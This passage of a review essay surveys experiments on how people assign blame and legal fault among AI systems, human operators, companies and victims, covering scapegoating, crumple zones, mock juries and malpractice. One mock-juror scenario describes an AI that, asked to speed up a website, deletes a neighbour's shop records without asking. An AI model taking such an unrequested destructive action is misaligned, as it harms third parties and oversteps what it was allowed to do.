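However, these results are in tension with those of Hidalgo and colleagues, whose participants judged human discrimination more harshly. This is possibly because readers of Hidalgo and colleagues' stories learned about the discrimination from an audit, whereas participants in the loan experiment had to notice it themselves. Two people who saw the analyst wrongly reject only women still described the analyst as fair. In the path model, blame begins with noticing that someone has broken a norm. People may be slower to notice bias in a human's errors than in a machine's, but judge the human more harshly once somebody points it out. Researchers could test this by adding an audit report to the loan experiment.

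### How much could the wording explain?

The table lists the names the researchers used. For the two driving studies, it gives the terms from the articles, because their main text does not quote the stories.

| Study | Name for the machine | Human counterpart | What people rated | Machine compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Machine driver, car | Driver | Blame and causation | Equal alone; lower beside a human when both erred |
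| Franklin and colleagues | Machine driver, automated vehicle | Driver | Blame and causation | Higher |
| Hidalgo and colleagues, falling tree | Driverless car | Driver | Harm and wrongness | Worse |
| Hidalgo and colleagues, tsunami | Algorithm | Politician | Harm and wrongness | Worse after a failed gamble |
| Hidalgo and colleagues, discrimination | Algorithm, police robots | Manager, recruiter, police officers | Wrongness and responsibility | Less responsible; slightly better in several cases |
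| Stuart and Kneer | Robot equipped with artificial intelligence | Employee, company | Blame | Lower, mainly after harm |
| Lima and colleagues | AI program | Judge | Blame | Equal |
| Mok and colleagues | Statistical model | Credit analyst | Fairness and trust | Worse |

What a machine is called does not predict whether people blame it more or less than a human. People judged an "algorithm" more harshly than a politician for gambling with a town, but less harshly than a manager for discriminating. "Artificial intelligence" received less blame than a human in one study and the same amount in another. People judged machines that drove cars more or less harshly than human drivers depending on the story, even though the machines had nearly identical names.

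Some of the biggest changes also occurred while the name stayed the same, so the name can't explain them. When Awad and colleagues gave a machine a human partner, its rating fell by 10 to 15 points. In the tsunami stories, people judged the algorithm as harshly as the politician when it chose the safe option, and much more harshly when it took a risk that failed.

The comparison also depends on what researchers measure. Stuart and Kneer's participants considered the robot's action as wrong as the employee's but blamed the robot less, so a study that asked only about wrongness would have found no difference between them. Attitudes to the company are another measure. In the Twitter experiment, people thought better of the company when an algorithm had made the mistake than when employees had.

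Wording could still affect the size of a gap. In the worker evaluation by Langer and colleagues, changing the system's name from "artificial intelligence" to "statistical model" removed more than a third of the fairness gap between the system and the human manager, but came nowhere near reversing it. Mok and colleagues used the name that did best in that test, and might have found a wider gap if they had written "AI".

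The gap in blame between human and machine drivers in the studies by Franklin and colleagues is small enough that it might disappear if the machine were called something else. If names shift blame as much as they shift fairness ratings, the results of a few studies could reverse. But nobody has shown that names shift blame that much, and blame and fairness ratings often follow different patterns.

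Some studies also described the machine instead of only naming it. Stuart and Kneer told participants that the robot could "take his own decisions", which makes it sound independent and male. Independence greatly increases how much people blame a machine, so this robot might have received even less blame if the story had simply called it an AI.

The human in the comparison can vary as much as the machine. A politician, a credit analyst and a supermarket's driver have different duties and reputations, and readers may forgive one more easily than another. Replacing the politician in the tsunami story with an emergency planner might change the gap in blame between human and algorithm, even if the algorithm stayed the same. In the tenant's case, people might blame a machine less than a careless clerk but more than an overworked one, whatever the newspaper called the machine.

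## Does blaming the machine let the people around it off?

People often give a machine some of the blame for its mistakes, but that doesn't show whether they put less blame on the supervisor who approved the decision to refuse the tenant, or on the city that employs her. Some writers predict that the machine becomes a scapegoat, so officials and firms escape blame they deserve. Others predict that the nearest human gets too much blame, because the machine can't be held to account and the people who built it are out of sight.

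### Scapegoats and crumple zones

The scapegoat prediction comes mostly from lawyers and ethicists who worry about public officials. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, quote a scenario by the legal scholar Harry Surden, in which a judge releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score and the defendant commits another crime. Critics can then point to the score that the judge ignored. Following the score is safer, because the judge can point to it if things go wrong. The prediction is that following a machine's advice should reduce blame and rejecting it should increase it.

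Judges may already act as if blaming the machine reduces their own blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright suspects that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation, but the public may not assign blame that way.

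The opposite prediction is that a human operator, called a "moral crumple zone," absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) took the term from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* had run a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But they had no instrument that showed the water level directly, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite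 weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish thinks the managers and the designers of the control room deserved some of the blame that the operators took.

The two predictions can both be true, because one compares the supervisor's blame with what she would get for deciding alone and the other compares it with what she deserves. Suppose people would give her 80 points of blame out of 100 if she had refused the tenant by herself, but 50 if she had only approved the system's refusal. Her blame falls by 30 points, as the scapegoat prediction says. But if she had forty seconds per case and could hardly have spotted the error, 50 points may still be far too many, as Elish would say. An experiment can measure the 30-point drop, but how much blame she deserves is a moral question.

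### Officials who take advice

Ozer and colleagues tested the scapegoat prediction in two preregistered experiments. In the first, Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who later killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. The judge either decided alone or had advice from "a computer algorithm designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts", an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice was either probation, which the judge accepted, or prison, which the judge rejected. Two representative samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, rated how much blame each party deserved from 1 to 10.

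Compared with a judge who decided alone, people put slightly more blame on a judge who followed the algorithm's advice (by 9% of the scale) and on one who rejected it (by 6%). They also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both.

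These effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations, and they made no difference to whether people would vote for the judge. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance, so the increase in blame may not be real. In both experiments, people blamed the judge who followed the algorithm at least as much as the judge who decided alone, which is good evidence against the drop in blame that the scapegoat prediction requires.

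Blame rose under some conditions. People who trusted experts most blamed a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice about 33% more than people who trusted experts least. Only a minority trusted experts enough to blame this judge more than one who had decided alone, which may be why rejecting the advice raised blame so little on average. In the first experiment, people who identified more strongly with the Republican Party also blamed the judge more when an algorithm had given advice, whether or not the judge followed it.

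Following the algorithm carried a different risk, because some people thought the judge had let it do the judge's job and blamed the judge more for that. One objection in the participants' comments was that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief explains about two-thirds of the effect of following the algorithm. The estimate is uncertain because the effect itself was not significant in this sample, and the researchers warn that the result is sensitive to the assumptions of their mediation analysis. Still, it fits the path model of blame, because a judge who hands over the duty to judge has broken a norm before anything goes wrong.

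The judge's story is only a limited guide to the tenant's case because the judge was always too lenient and someone died, whereas the supervisor was too strict and the tenant fell behind on her rent. The machine was also described as a "computer algorithm" in every version, so the experiments didn't test whether the word "AI" would have excused the judge.

### Reviewers with less to do

People hold an official less responsible when the official does less of the work. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, had each of 300 adults who were not legal experts read one of three stories about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. The stories differed in how the AI and a human reviewer divided the work. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how responsible the AI and the reviewer each were, and how much control the reviewer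 had over the decision.

| What the AI did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Reviewer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.07 |
| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect and change | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.32 |

From the first story to the last, participants' ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell by 1.69 points, and their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose by 2.77. They rated the two separately, and the ratings combined questions about blame, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors.

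This looks like the reduced blame that the scapegoat prediction describes, but the reviewer in the last story had also done much less. If a junior clerk had done the analysis and the reviewer had only checked the procedure, people might have excused the reviewer just as much. Liu and Li didn't test that version, and they point out that the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene changed together. Their records don't show why 18 of the 318 people they approached are missing from the analysis, or whether any of those 18 had already read a story.

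The judge in the experiments by Ozer and colleagues always made the decision, with or without the algorithm's advice, which would explain why the advice didn't reduce the blame on the judge. Whether people excuse the supervisor in the tenant's case may therefore depend on how much they learn about her job. Readers may picture someone like the judge if a newspaper reports only that a supervisor approved the refusal, but someone like the reviewer in the last story if it adds that she had forty seconds per case and saw one word on a screen.

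### Operators who take over

Elish's evidence consists of a few famous accidents. Avery (2021) calls it anecdotal in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, and tested the idea on Americans eligible for jury service. In the first experiment, 30 people read sixteen short reports of crashes. In each, the AI in a partly self-driving car prompted the driver to take over before the crash. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was, and whether the crash came moments after the handover or half an hour later. Participants answered "Who is at fault?" on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

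The average answer was 12.5, and none of the sixteen reports averaged 28 or more. Avery then replaced "the AI" at the top of the scale with its developers for one new group of 30, which averaged 12.5, and with the company that created it for another, which averaged 15.4. Another 35 people answered questions about blame, causation and legal liability, and they also overwhelmingly held the driver responsible.

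Avery concludes that people over-blame the operator, treating 50, or equal fault, as the neutral point. But a driver who had been at the wheel for half an hour before crashing probably deserves most of the blame. The low averages are harder to defend for the reports in which the driver had only moments to react. The developers and the company benefited most in these stories, since readers hardly faulted them even when the car had handed over control at a bad time.

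Avery's second experiment has a better baseline, a human expert with the same record as the AI. In the scenario, a 26-year-old Black man was charged with assault, for which bail of $5,000 would have been more usual. An adviser recommended $40,000 and the judge agreed, so the man stayed in jail until the charges were dropped. Auditors later concluded that the decision might have been racially biased. The adviser was an AI for half of the 130 participants and the human expert for the rest. On a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), fault averaged 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert, so people placed more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was a machine. The gap is about 9 points, but Avery's test statistic implies that the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points.

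A single scale can't show whether people blamed the judge more or the adviser less, but the second is more likely. Studies by Ozer and colleagues and by Awad and colleagues used separate ratings, and blame for the human hardly depended on whether the other party was a machine or a person. Avery's participants also saw much less moral capacity in the AI (17.6 out of 100) than in the human expert (50.5) or the judge (63.4), and they assigned slightly more fault to parties they saw as having more moral capacity.

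If that is right, the judge gets a larger share of the blame but isn't blamed more harshly than before. That could matter a great deal to a defendant in a civil trial, where jurors may hear that the AI cannot bear any of the fault.

Avery also tested a remedy with another 80 people. All of them read the bail story with the AI adviser, and half also read about research showing that people who take over from machines tend to perform badly. Average fault moved from 38.3 to 49.4, almost exactly equal fault. The extra text said plainly that such handovers set people up to fail, so some participants may have given the answer it suggested. But the direction of the shift makes sense if people excuse an operator who they believe had little chance of preventing the harm.

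### When no one is in charge of the other

In all of these stories, a human either made the final decision or took over from the machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. In three experiments, 628 people read stories about driving, medicine or the military in which each agent either broke or followed a norm.

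In the first two experiments, people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who didn't, and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Blaming a machine can therefore reduce the blame on a human, but blaming a human also reduced the blame on the other agent, so machines weren't especially effective scapegoats.

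In experiments by Ozer and colleagues, by contrast, participants blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. The judge's position probably explains the difference. Two drivers who collide can each point to the other's mistake, but a judge is responsible for checking the advice, so a mistake in the advice is partly the judge's mistake too. The supervisor in the tenant's case is in the same position if people think checking the system was a real part of her job.

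The supervisor's superiors may also get more blame when a machine replaces her staff. Hidalgo and colleagues found that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. This seems to contradict Elish, who describes blame falling on operators, usually near the bottom of the chain. Both patterns could arise if blame goes to whichever humans remain, such as the supervisor and the city when a system replaces the clerk who assessed applications, or the official who used the advice when it replaces an expert adviser. In the hospital study discussed earlier, people likewise held a hospital more responsible for an error by an AI alone than for one by its staff.

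This pattern doesn't reliably help or hurt a firm. Joo found tentative evidence that a company receives less blame when its AI seems human, while in Carro and Lagnado's stories, people blamed the user less when the developer had been careless. Companies probably benefit most when the story never mentions them, as at Three Mile Island, where the early headlines were about the operators.

### Delegating to escape punishment

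In all these experiments, participants judged characters in stories and paid nothing for their judgements. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, used real money to test whether people can escape punishment by handing a task to a machine. In a laboratory at a German university, 149 people each solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether a third person's payment would depend on the chooser's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for 76 people and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the humans in the room.

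Participants could also raise or lower the payment of the person whose choice had affected them by up to 40 units. They set these amounts in advance for each possible outcome. Ten units were worth one euro. The table gives the average amounts after a failure.

| Whose answers failed | Delegate was a human | Delegate was a machine |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's own | +7.29 | +8.53 |
| The delegate's | +8.26 | +12.96 |
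| Gain from having delegated | 0.97 | 4.43 |

On average, people rewarded decision-makers even after a failure. They gave 4.43 units (about 44 cents) more when a machine had failed than when the decision-maker had, but almost no more when the decision-maker had delegated to another person who failed. After a success, rewards did not differ significantly whether the decision-maker, another person or a machine had done the work.

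Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine can help people evade punishment but delegating to a human can't. However, they tested whether the gain from each kind of delegation differed from zero, not whether the two gains differed from each other. The published p-values imply a gap between the gains of about 3.5 units, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 9. So the data do not reliably show that a machine protects people better than a human delegate does.

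Participants also did not clearly try to use that protection. Delegation rates were 56% for the machine and 46% for the human, a difference that could easily be chance. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, which is a decent reason to let someone else's answers count. With so few participants, however, a real difference of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected, and nobody had told them that a machine would protect them.

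In another experiment with real punishments, Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, participants could punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice from an AI, a human or no one. They punished selfish people less after selfish advice than after no advice, and more after generous advice. They saw people who followed AI advice as more responsible than people who followed human advice, but punished both groups about equally.

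So bad advice partly excused these people, though it had not excused the judge. This could be because a judge, unlike a private person, has a professional duty to ignore bad advice.

### What users feel

How responsible people feel for a decision may differ from how responsible observers judge them to be, and there is less evidence about people's own feelings. Feier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people divided money between themselves and someone else, sharing the decision with either another person or a machine. They felt about equally responsible and guilty in both cases. They made slightly fewer selfish choices with a machine, but the difference was not significant.

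Other experiments measured how people behaved instead of asking about their feelings. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether an AI or a human had written it, while advice encouraging honesty had no effect. Telling people whether the adviser was an algorithm made no difference to how they behaved. This is one of the few tests that varied what people knew about the source. It suggests that people tempted to cheat do not need the word "AI" as an excuse, since human advice works as well.

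People seem readier to cheat when they don't have to spell out what they want. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, people were more likely to cheat when a machine carried out the task, and over 80% cheated when they only had to give the machine a goal. When they had to write explicit rules for it, about 75% stayed honest, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, thinks AI creates a "convenient moral distance" between people and their actions. That is plausible, but we can't tell from their choices alone whether people felt less responsible. Some may have felt just as responsible but liked being able to deny it.

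Carro and Lagnado found that people also blame a user much less for giving an AI a vague, harmless-sounding goal than for ordering it to commit a crime. Someone who gives a machine a goal may therefore find it easier to behave badly and also receive less blame for it. For example, if a city told a learning system to cut spending on benefits by a tenth, and the system then refused single mothers, officials could say, perhaps sincerely, that nobody had asked for that. They would have no such excuse if they had told the software to refuse single mothers.

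A supervisor will stop such a system only if she wants to. In one set-up in *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), people who could correct a machine's bad decisions took advantage of them instead. The supervisor in the tenant's case has no personal stake in the refusal, but each refusal saves her department money. If her managers judge her by how much she saves, she has a reason to approve the system's mistakes as well as its correct decisions.

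## Where does the blame go when jurors cannot assign it to the machine?

In most of the experiments so far, people could blame the machine as much as they liked. An American jury dividing up the fault for an accident can't assign any to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay. A juror who thinks the machine was 30% at fault has to assign that 30% to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues, whose mock jurors tested the path model of blame, designed their experiment mainly to find out who gets that share. They call it blame leakage when fault moves from the AI to its user or its victim rather than to the company that runs it.

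### Three rounds of dividing fault

The 199 participants were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. They first learned a simplified legal test. A party is at fault only if it took less care than a reasonable party would, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four accidents, all with a loss of $100,000:

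- Fake kidnapping: a fan uses several voice-cloning tools, one of them a generative AI system, to make recordings of an influencer crying that she has been kidnapped. He shares them on a forum, and a scammer plays one to her husband, who pays.
- Weight-loss plan: a man follows an AI diet plan that a friend passed on, along with the friend's own suggestion of a weekly fast. He ignores the plan's warning about kidney conditions and ends up in hospital.
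- Leaked manuscript: an editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which trains on it and later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The publisher cancels the book.
- Data loss: a restaurant owner asks an AI system to speed up his website, which shares a server with his neighbour's online shop. It deletes the shop's records without asking.

In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. In the second round, they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages of fault into payments, and a calculator showed the amounts as they typed.

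Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so in 97 of 389 judgements. People gave the AI some fault in 40% of judgements about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data, but only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. Nothing in the kidnapping and diet stories showed that the AI's output had caused the harm. Most people who blamed the AI therefore had a reason to think it had done some damage.

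In their explanations, participants differed on how independent the machine was. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate blame. Another gave the AI 20% for the manuscript leak but added that "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". The weak link described earlier between blaming the AI and believing that AI can feel may partly reflect how little that belief varied, since two-thirds of participants gave AI the lowest possible score for feeling pain and pleasure.

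### Where the machine's share went

How often blame leaked depends on where one thinks it should have gone, and Nguyen and colleagues used two standards for this. Under the absolute standard, the company should take on the AI's whole share. Under the proportional standard, the three remaining parties should split the AI's share in proportion to their own.

Three participants' judgements about the manuscript show how the absolute and proportional measures of leakage differ. In the first round, all three assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, which left out the AI, the first participant moved its entire 15% to the company, so nothing leaked. The second scaled up everyone's share proportionally, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%, which is leakage on the absolute measure but not on the proportional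 one. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which is leakage on both measures because the company's share fell below its original 40%.

| Who received leaked blame | Absolute yardstick (97 judgements) | Proportional yardstick (95 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

Most of the 73% therefore comes from jurors who roughly kept their original opinion of everyone else. The 27% better measures how often jurors thought less of the victim or the user once they could no longer blame the machine. The absolute measure may matter more for the victim, though, because a larger share of fault costs her money whether a juror meant to blame her more or only did the arithmetic.

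Both yardsticks have some support in law. An employer is usually liable for an employee's entire share of fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two. If a company would be liable for a careless clerk, it seems odd for it to pay less because it replaced the clerk with an AI. On the other hand, when a defendant cannot pay, American courts commonly divide the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In a Californian case from 1983, shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%.

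The 73% should be read with caution. Even a juror who gave the AI 10% and then moved two points to the victim counts as a leak. The published percentages also imply that 25 of the 97 judgements concerned the kidnapping and the diet, where the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so giving it the AI's share would have been hard to justify.

A more basic problem is that the first round asked about the AI's fault. Real verdict forms don't list the AI as a party, so real jurors never assign it a percentage that they then have to move. Nguyen and colleagues had no group that started with only the three parties other than the AI. Such a group would show whether people who privately blame the machine end up with the same final shares, or whether asking about the AI created some of the blame that later shifted to the other parties.

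### From percentages to money

When jurors shift blame elsewhere, the victim may lose compensation. How much she loses depends partly on how her American state treats her own fault. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces her compensation by her share of the fault, so a victim who is 10% at fault can recover at most 90% of her loss. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. Maryland's highest court kept this rule in 2013. Many states compromise by denying compensation only to victims whose share reaches 50% or 51%.

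The other set of rules covers cases with several defendants. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, and if one has no money, the victim bears the loss of that share. Under joint and several liability, she can collect everything she is owed from any defendant who is even slightly at fault. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half of the fault.

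Suppose a victim has lost $100,000, and a jury wants to put 40% of the fault on the company, 20% on the user, 10% on the victim and 30% on the AI. If the 30% stayed with the AI and each defendant paid only for its own share, the victim would collect at most $60,000, and nobody would pay the AI's part. Since jurors can't assign fault to the AI, they might give its 30% to the company, spread it among the other three in proportion to their shares (by dividing each share by 0.7), or split it equally between the victim and the company. The table shows what the victim can then recover, with comparative negligence applied in every column except the last.

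| Where the AI's 30% goes | Company / user / victim | Proportionate liability, both can pay | Proportionate liability, user has no money | Joint and several liability, user has no money | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 70% / 20% / 10% | $90,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| In proportion | 57.1% / 28.6% / 14.3% | $85,714 | $57,143 | $85,714 | $0 |
| Half to the victim, half to the company | 55% / 20% / 25% | $75,000 | $55,000 | $75,000 | $0 |

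When blame shifts to the user, the victim loses no money as long as the user can pay. If he can't, joint and several liability protects her by making the company cover his share. No rule in the table protects her when blame shifts to her, and she recovers $15,000 less in the bottom row than in the top one.

Contributory negligence gives the same result in every row because the victim already had 10% of the fault. If she had started with none, spreading the AI's share in proportion to the other parties' fault would leave her at zero, and she could recover her whole $100,000 loss. If even one percentage point shifted to her, she would recover nothing.

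Thresholds can have a similar effect on the company's liability. If the jury gave half of the AI's share to the victim and half to the user, the company's share would stay at 40%. In a state that applies joint and several liability only to defendants at least 51% at fault, the victim would recover $40,000 if the user could not pay.

In the tenant's case, the "user" is the supervisor, who works for the city. Leaving aside the special protections that governments often have in court, the city would normally be liable for her share of the blame too. Shifting blame from the system to the supervisor would therefore cost the tenant little, but shifting it to the tenant herself, perhaps for an ambiguous line on her form, would reduce the damages she could recover.

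### Do jurors bend the fault to fit the rule?

Jurors who know that a victim who is 1% at fault will get nothing might decide that she wasn't at fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested this. Before the third round, they taught two-thirds of the participants a rule with a sharp cut-off. The rest learned only comparative negligence and proportionate liability, which have no cut-off.

Among people who learned a cut-off rule, only 10 of 258 judgements crossed the cut-off, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, who had not heard of it, 3 of 131 did. Across all four rules, learning the cut-off raised the chance of ending on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a reliable effect.

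The participants who crossed seldom mentioned money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and otherwise repeated the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, although the story didn't mention this. Four participants who crossed in the victim's favour left the explanation blank or gave the same reasons as before, so the researchers could not always tell whether someone had changed their mind about blame or had only adjusted the percentages to get the outcome they wanted.

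The test of contributory negligence was fairly weak, because most participants had not put the victim's share of fault close enough to zero to be tempted to drop it. Of the 58 judgements by people who learned this rule, only 14 had put the victim between 1% and 20% at fault, and one of those fell to zero. In the other 13, jurors still found the victim slightly at fault, even though they could see that the victim would then recover nothing.

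Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. They estimated the effect of joint and several liability at 0.6 points, but the interval runs from −6.4 to 7.5, so the rule could still tempt jurors somewhat. Participants had learned the rule through examples in which only the company had money, but the accident stories didn't say whether the user could pay, so some may have seen little reason to find the company at fault. American courts often keep information about ability to pay from juries, but real jurors may guess that a company has more money than its customer.

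### Doctors who disagree with an AI

In malpractice trials, jurors often judge one doctor instead of dividing fault among several parties. They can't blame the machine either, but its advice can change how they see the doctor.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A total of 2,060 people completed the survey in March 2020, and the researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding about a third, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

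In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with new participants, including 1,202 Americans. The table shows how reasonable the American participants found the doctor in each version.

| Dose the doctor gave | 2020: AI had advised it | 2020: AI had advised the other dose | 2023: AI had advised it | 2023: AI had advised the other dose |
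|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Five times larger | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose he gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. So participants cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether he had followed normal practice. By 2023, following the AI's advice raised his rating by only 0.42 points, again for both doses.

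Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the order of the four versions was the same, but the advantage of having the AI on one's side shrank by about two-thirds. Familiarity with AI's mistakes may explain the drop, since the later survey took place after ChatGPT had become popular. Changes to the survey could also explain it, because the later version asked a somewhat different question and told participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit. The two explanations are hard to separate because no experiment can vary only the year.

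The researchers also surveyed 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint. The doctors were on average 0.67 points more lenient than the American public. But they too rated a colleague who had rejected the AI's standard advice lower (5.31) than one who had accepted it (6.03).

In both studies, every doctor had received advice from an AI. As Tobia and colleagues point out, their results can't show whether consulting an AI raises or lowers a doctor's risk of liability compared with not using one. A study in *NEJM AI* made that comparison, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people judged two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed in a stroke patient and the other over a missed abnormality in a patient's chest. Some read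 that the radiologist had worked without AI. Others read that an AI had either missed the problem too or found it, and some of these were also told how often the AI was wrong.

| Brain-bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

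An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little or no protection. With roughly 260 people in each group, a six-point gap could easily be chance. An AI that had spotted the bleed was much more damaging to the radiologist's defense. In the path model's terms, it made the harm look preventable, because jurors could see that the AI had found what the radiologist missed.

Telling jurors how often the AI missed problems helped the radiologist considerably. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often suppose that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". The effect of the error rate fits that idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that jurors learn from the rate that bleeds are easy to miss, whatever they believe about AI.

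This result seems to conflict with the experiments by Ozer and colleagues, in which rejecting an algorithm's advice increased blame on a judge only slightly. A likely reason is that a brain scan has a correct reading at the time of the decision, whereas nobody could know then whether a driver would offend again. The tenant's eligibility is more like the brain scan, since her income was on the form. If the city's system had correctly marked her as eligible and the supervisor had overruled it, jurors would probably be harsh on the supervisor.

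How the doctor worked with the AI also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When he read the scan once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty to the patient. When he read it both before and after the warning, 53% did. The mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both cases, so the extra reading must have made him seem more careful. According to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, it isn't known whether reading a scan twice would help when the AI misses the problem too.

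In the tenant's case, the machine made the error and the supervisor accepted it, so the closest comparison is the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. This suggests jurors would judge the supervisor much as they would if she had made the mistake alone.

### Would people take the decision to court?

Jurors decide only the cases that somebody brings, and people might not contest a machine's decision if they didn't know whom to blame for it. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues tested this in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), a study for the research organisation RAND with a representative sample of 5,000 Americans.

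Participants read about a well-qualified applicant who didn't get a job, and then about a state that rejected an unemployed person's valid benefits claim as possible fraud. An "Artificial Intelligence algorithm" made the decision in some versions and human staff in others. The benefits story closely resembles the tenant's case. Treyger and colleagues based it on real events in Michigan, where a system called MiDAS wrongly accused thousands of claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

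In the benefit story, 70% of participants thought the process was unfair when an algorithm made the decision, compared with 41.5% when people made it. For the job applicant, the figures were 65% and 23%. The gap in the benefit story was partly due to the order of the stories, because participants who had already read about an AI rejecting the applicant judged the second algorithm more harshly. Participants also thought the algorithm was more likely than people to make too many mistakes (72% against 56%), but not reliably more likely to be biased.

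The researchers then asked what participants would do in the claimant's place. They report the answers only of those who thought the process unfair.

| Likely response to the rejected benefit claim | Algorithm | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Take no action | 24% | 33% |
| Complain or appeal | 87% | 80% |
| File a lawsuit | 43% | 41% |
| Join a class action | 61% | 56% |

These differences were small but, except for lawsuits, statistically significant. The table probably understates how much more often people would contest the algorithm, because many more of them thought it unfair. Multiplying the share who thought the process unfair by the share of those who would probably complain or appeal gives about 61% of everyone who read about the algorithm, compared with 33% of those who read about human staff. For lawsuits, the figures are 30% and 17%. These are minimum estimates, since some people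 who thought the process fair might have appealed too.

The survey gives little support to the worry that people give up when a machine has made the decision, though suing takes money and time, and people who say they would sue may not do it. Treyger and colleagues asked whether people would take legal action but not against whom. Someone may want to contest a decision without knowing whether to sue the state, the agency or the software company.

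### What online mock jurors can show

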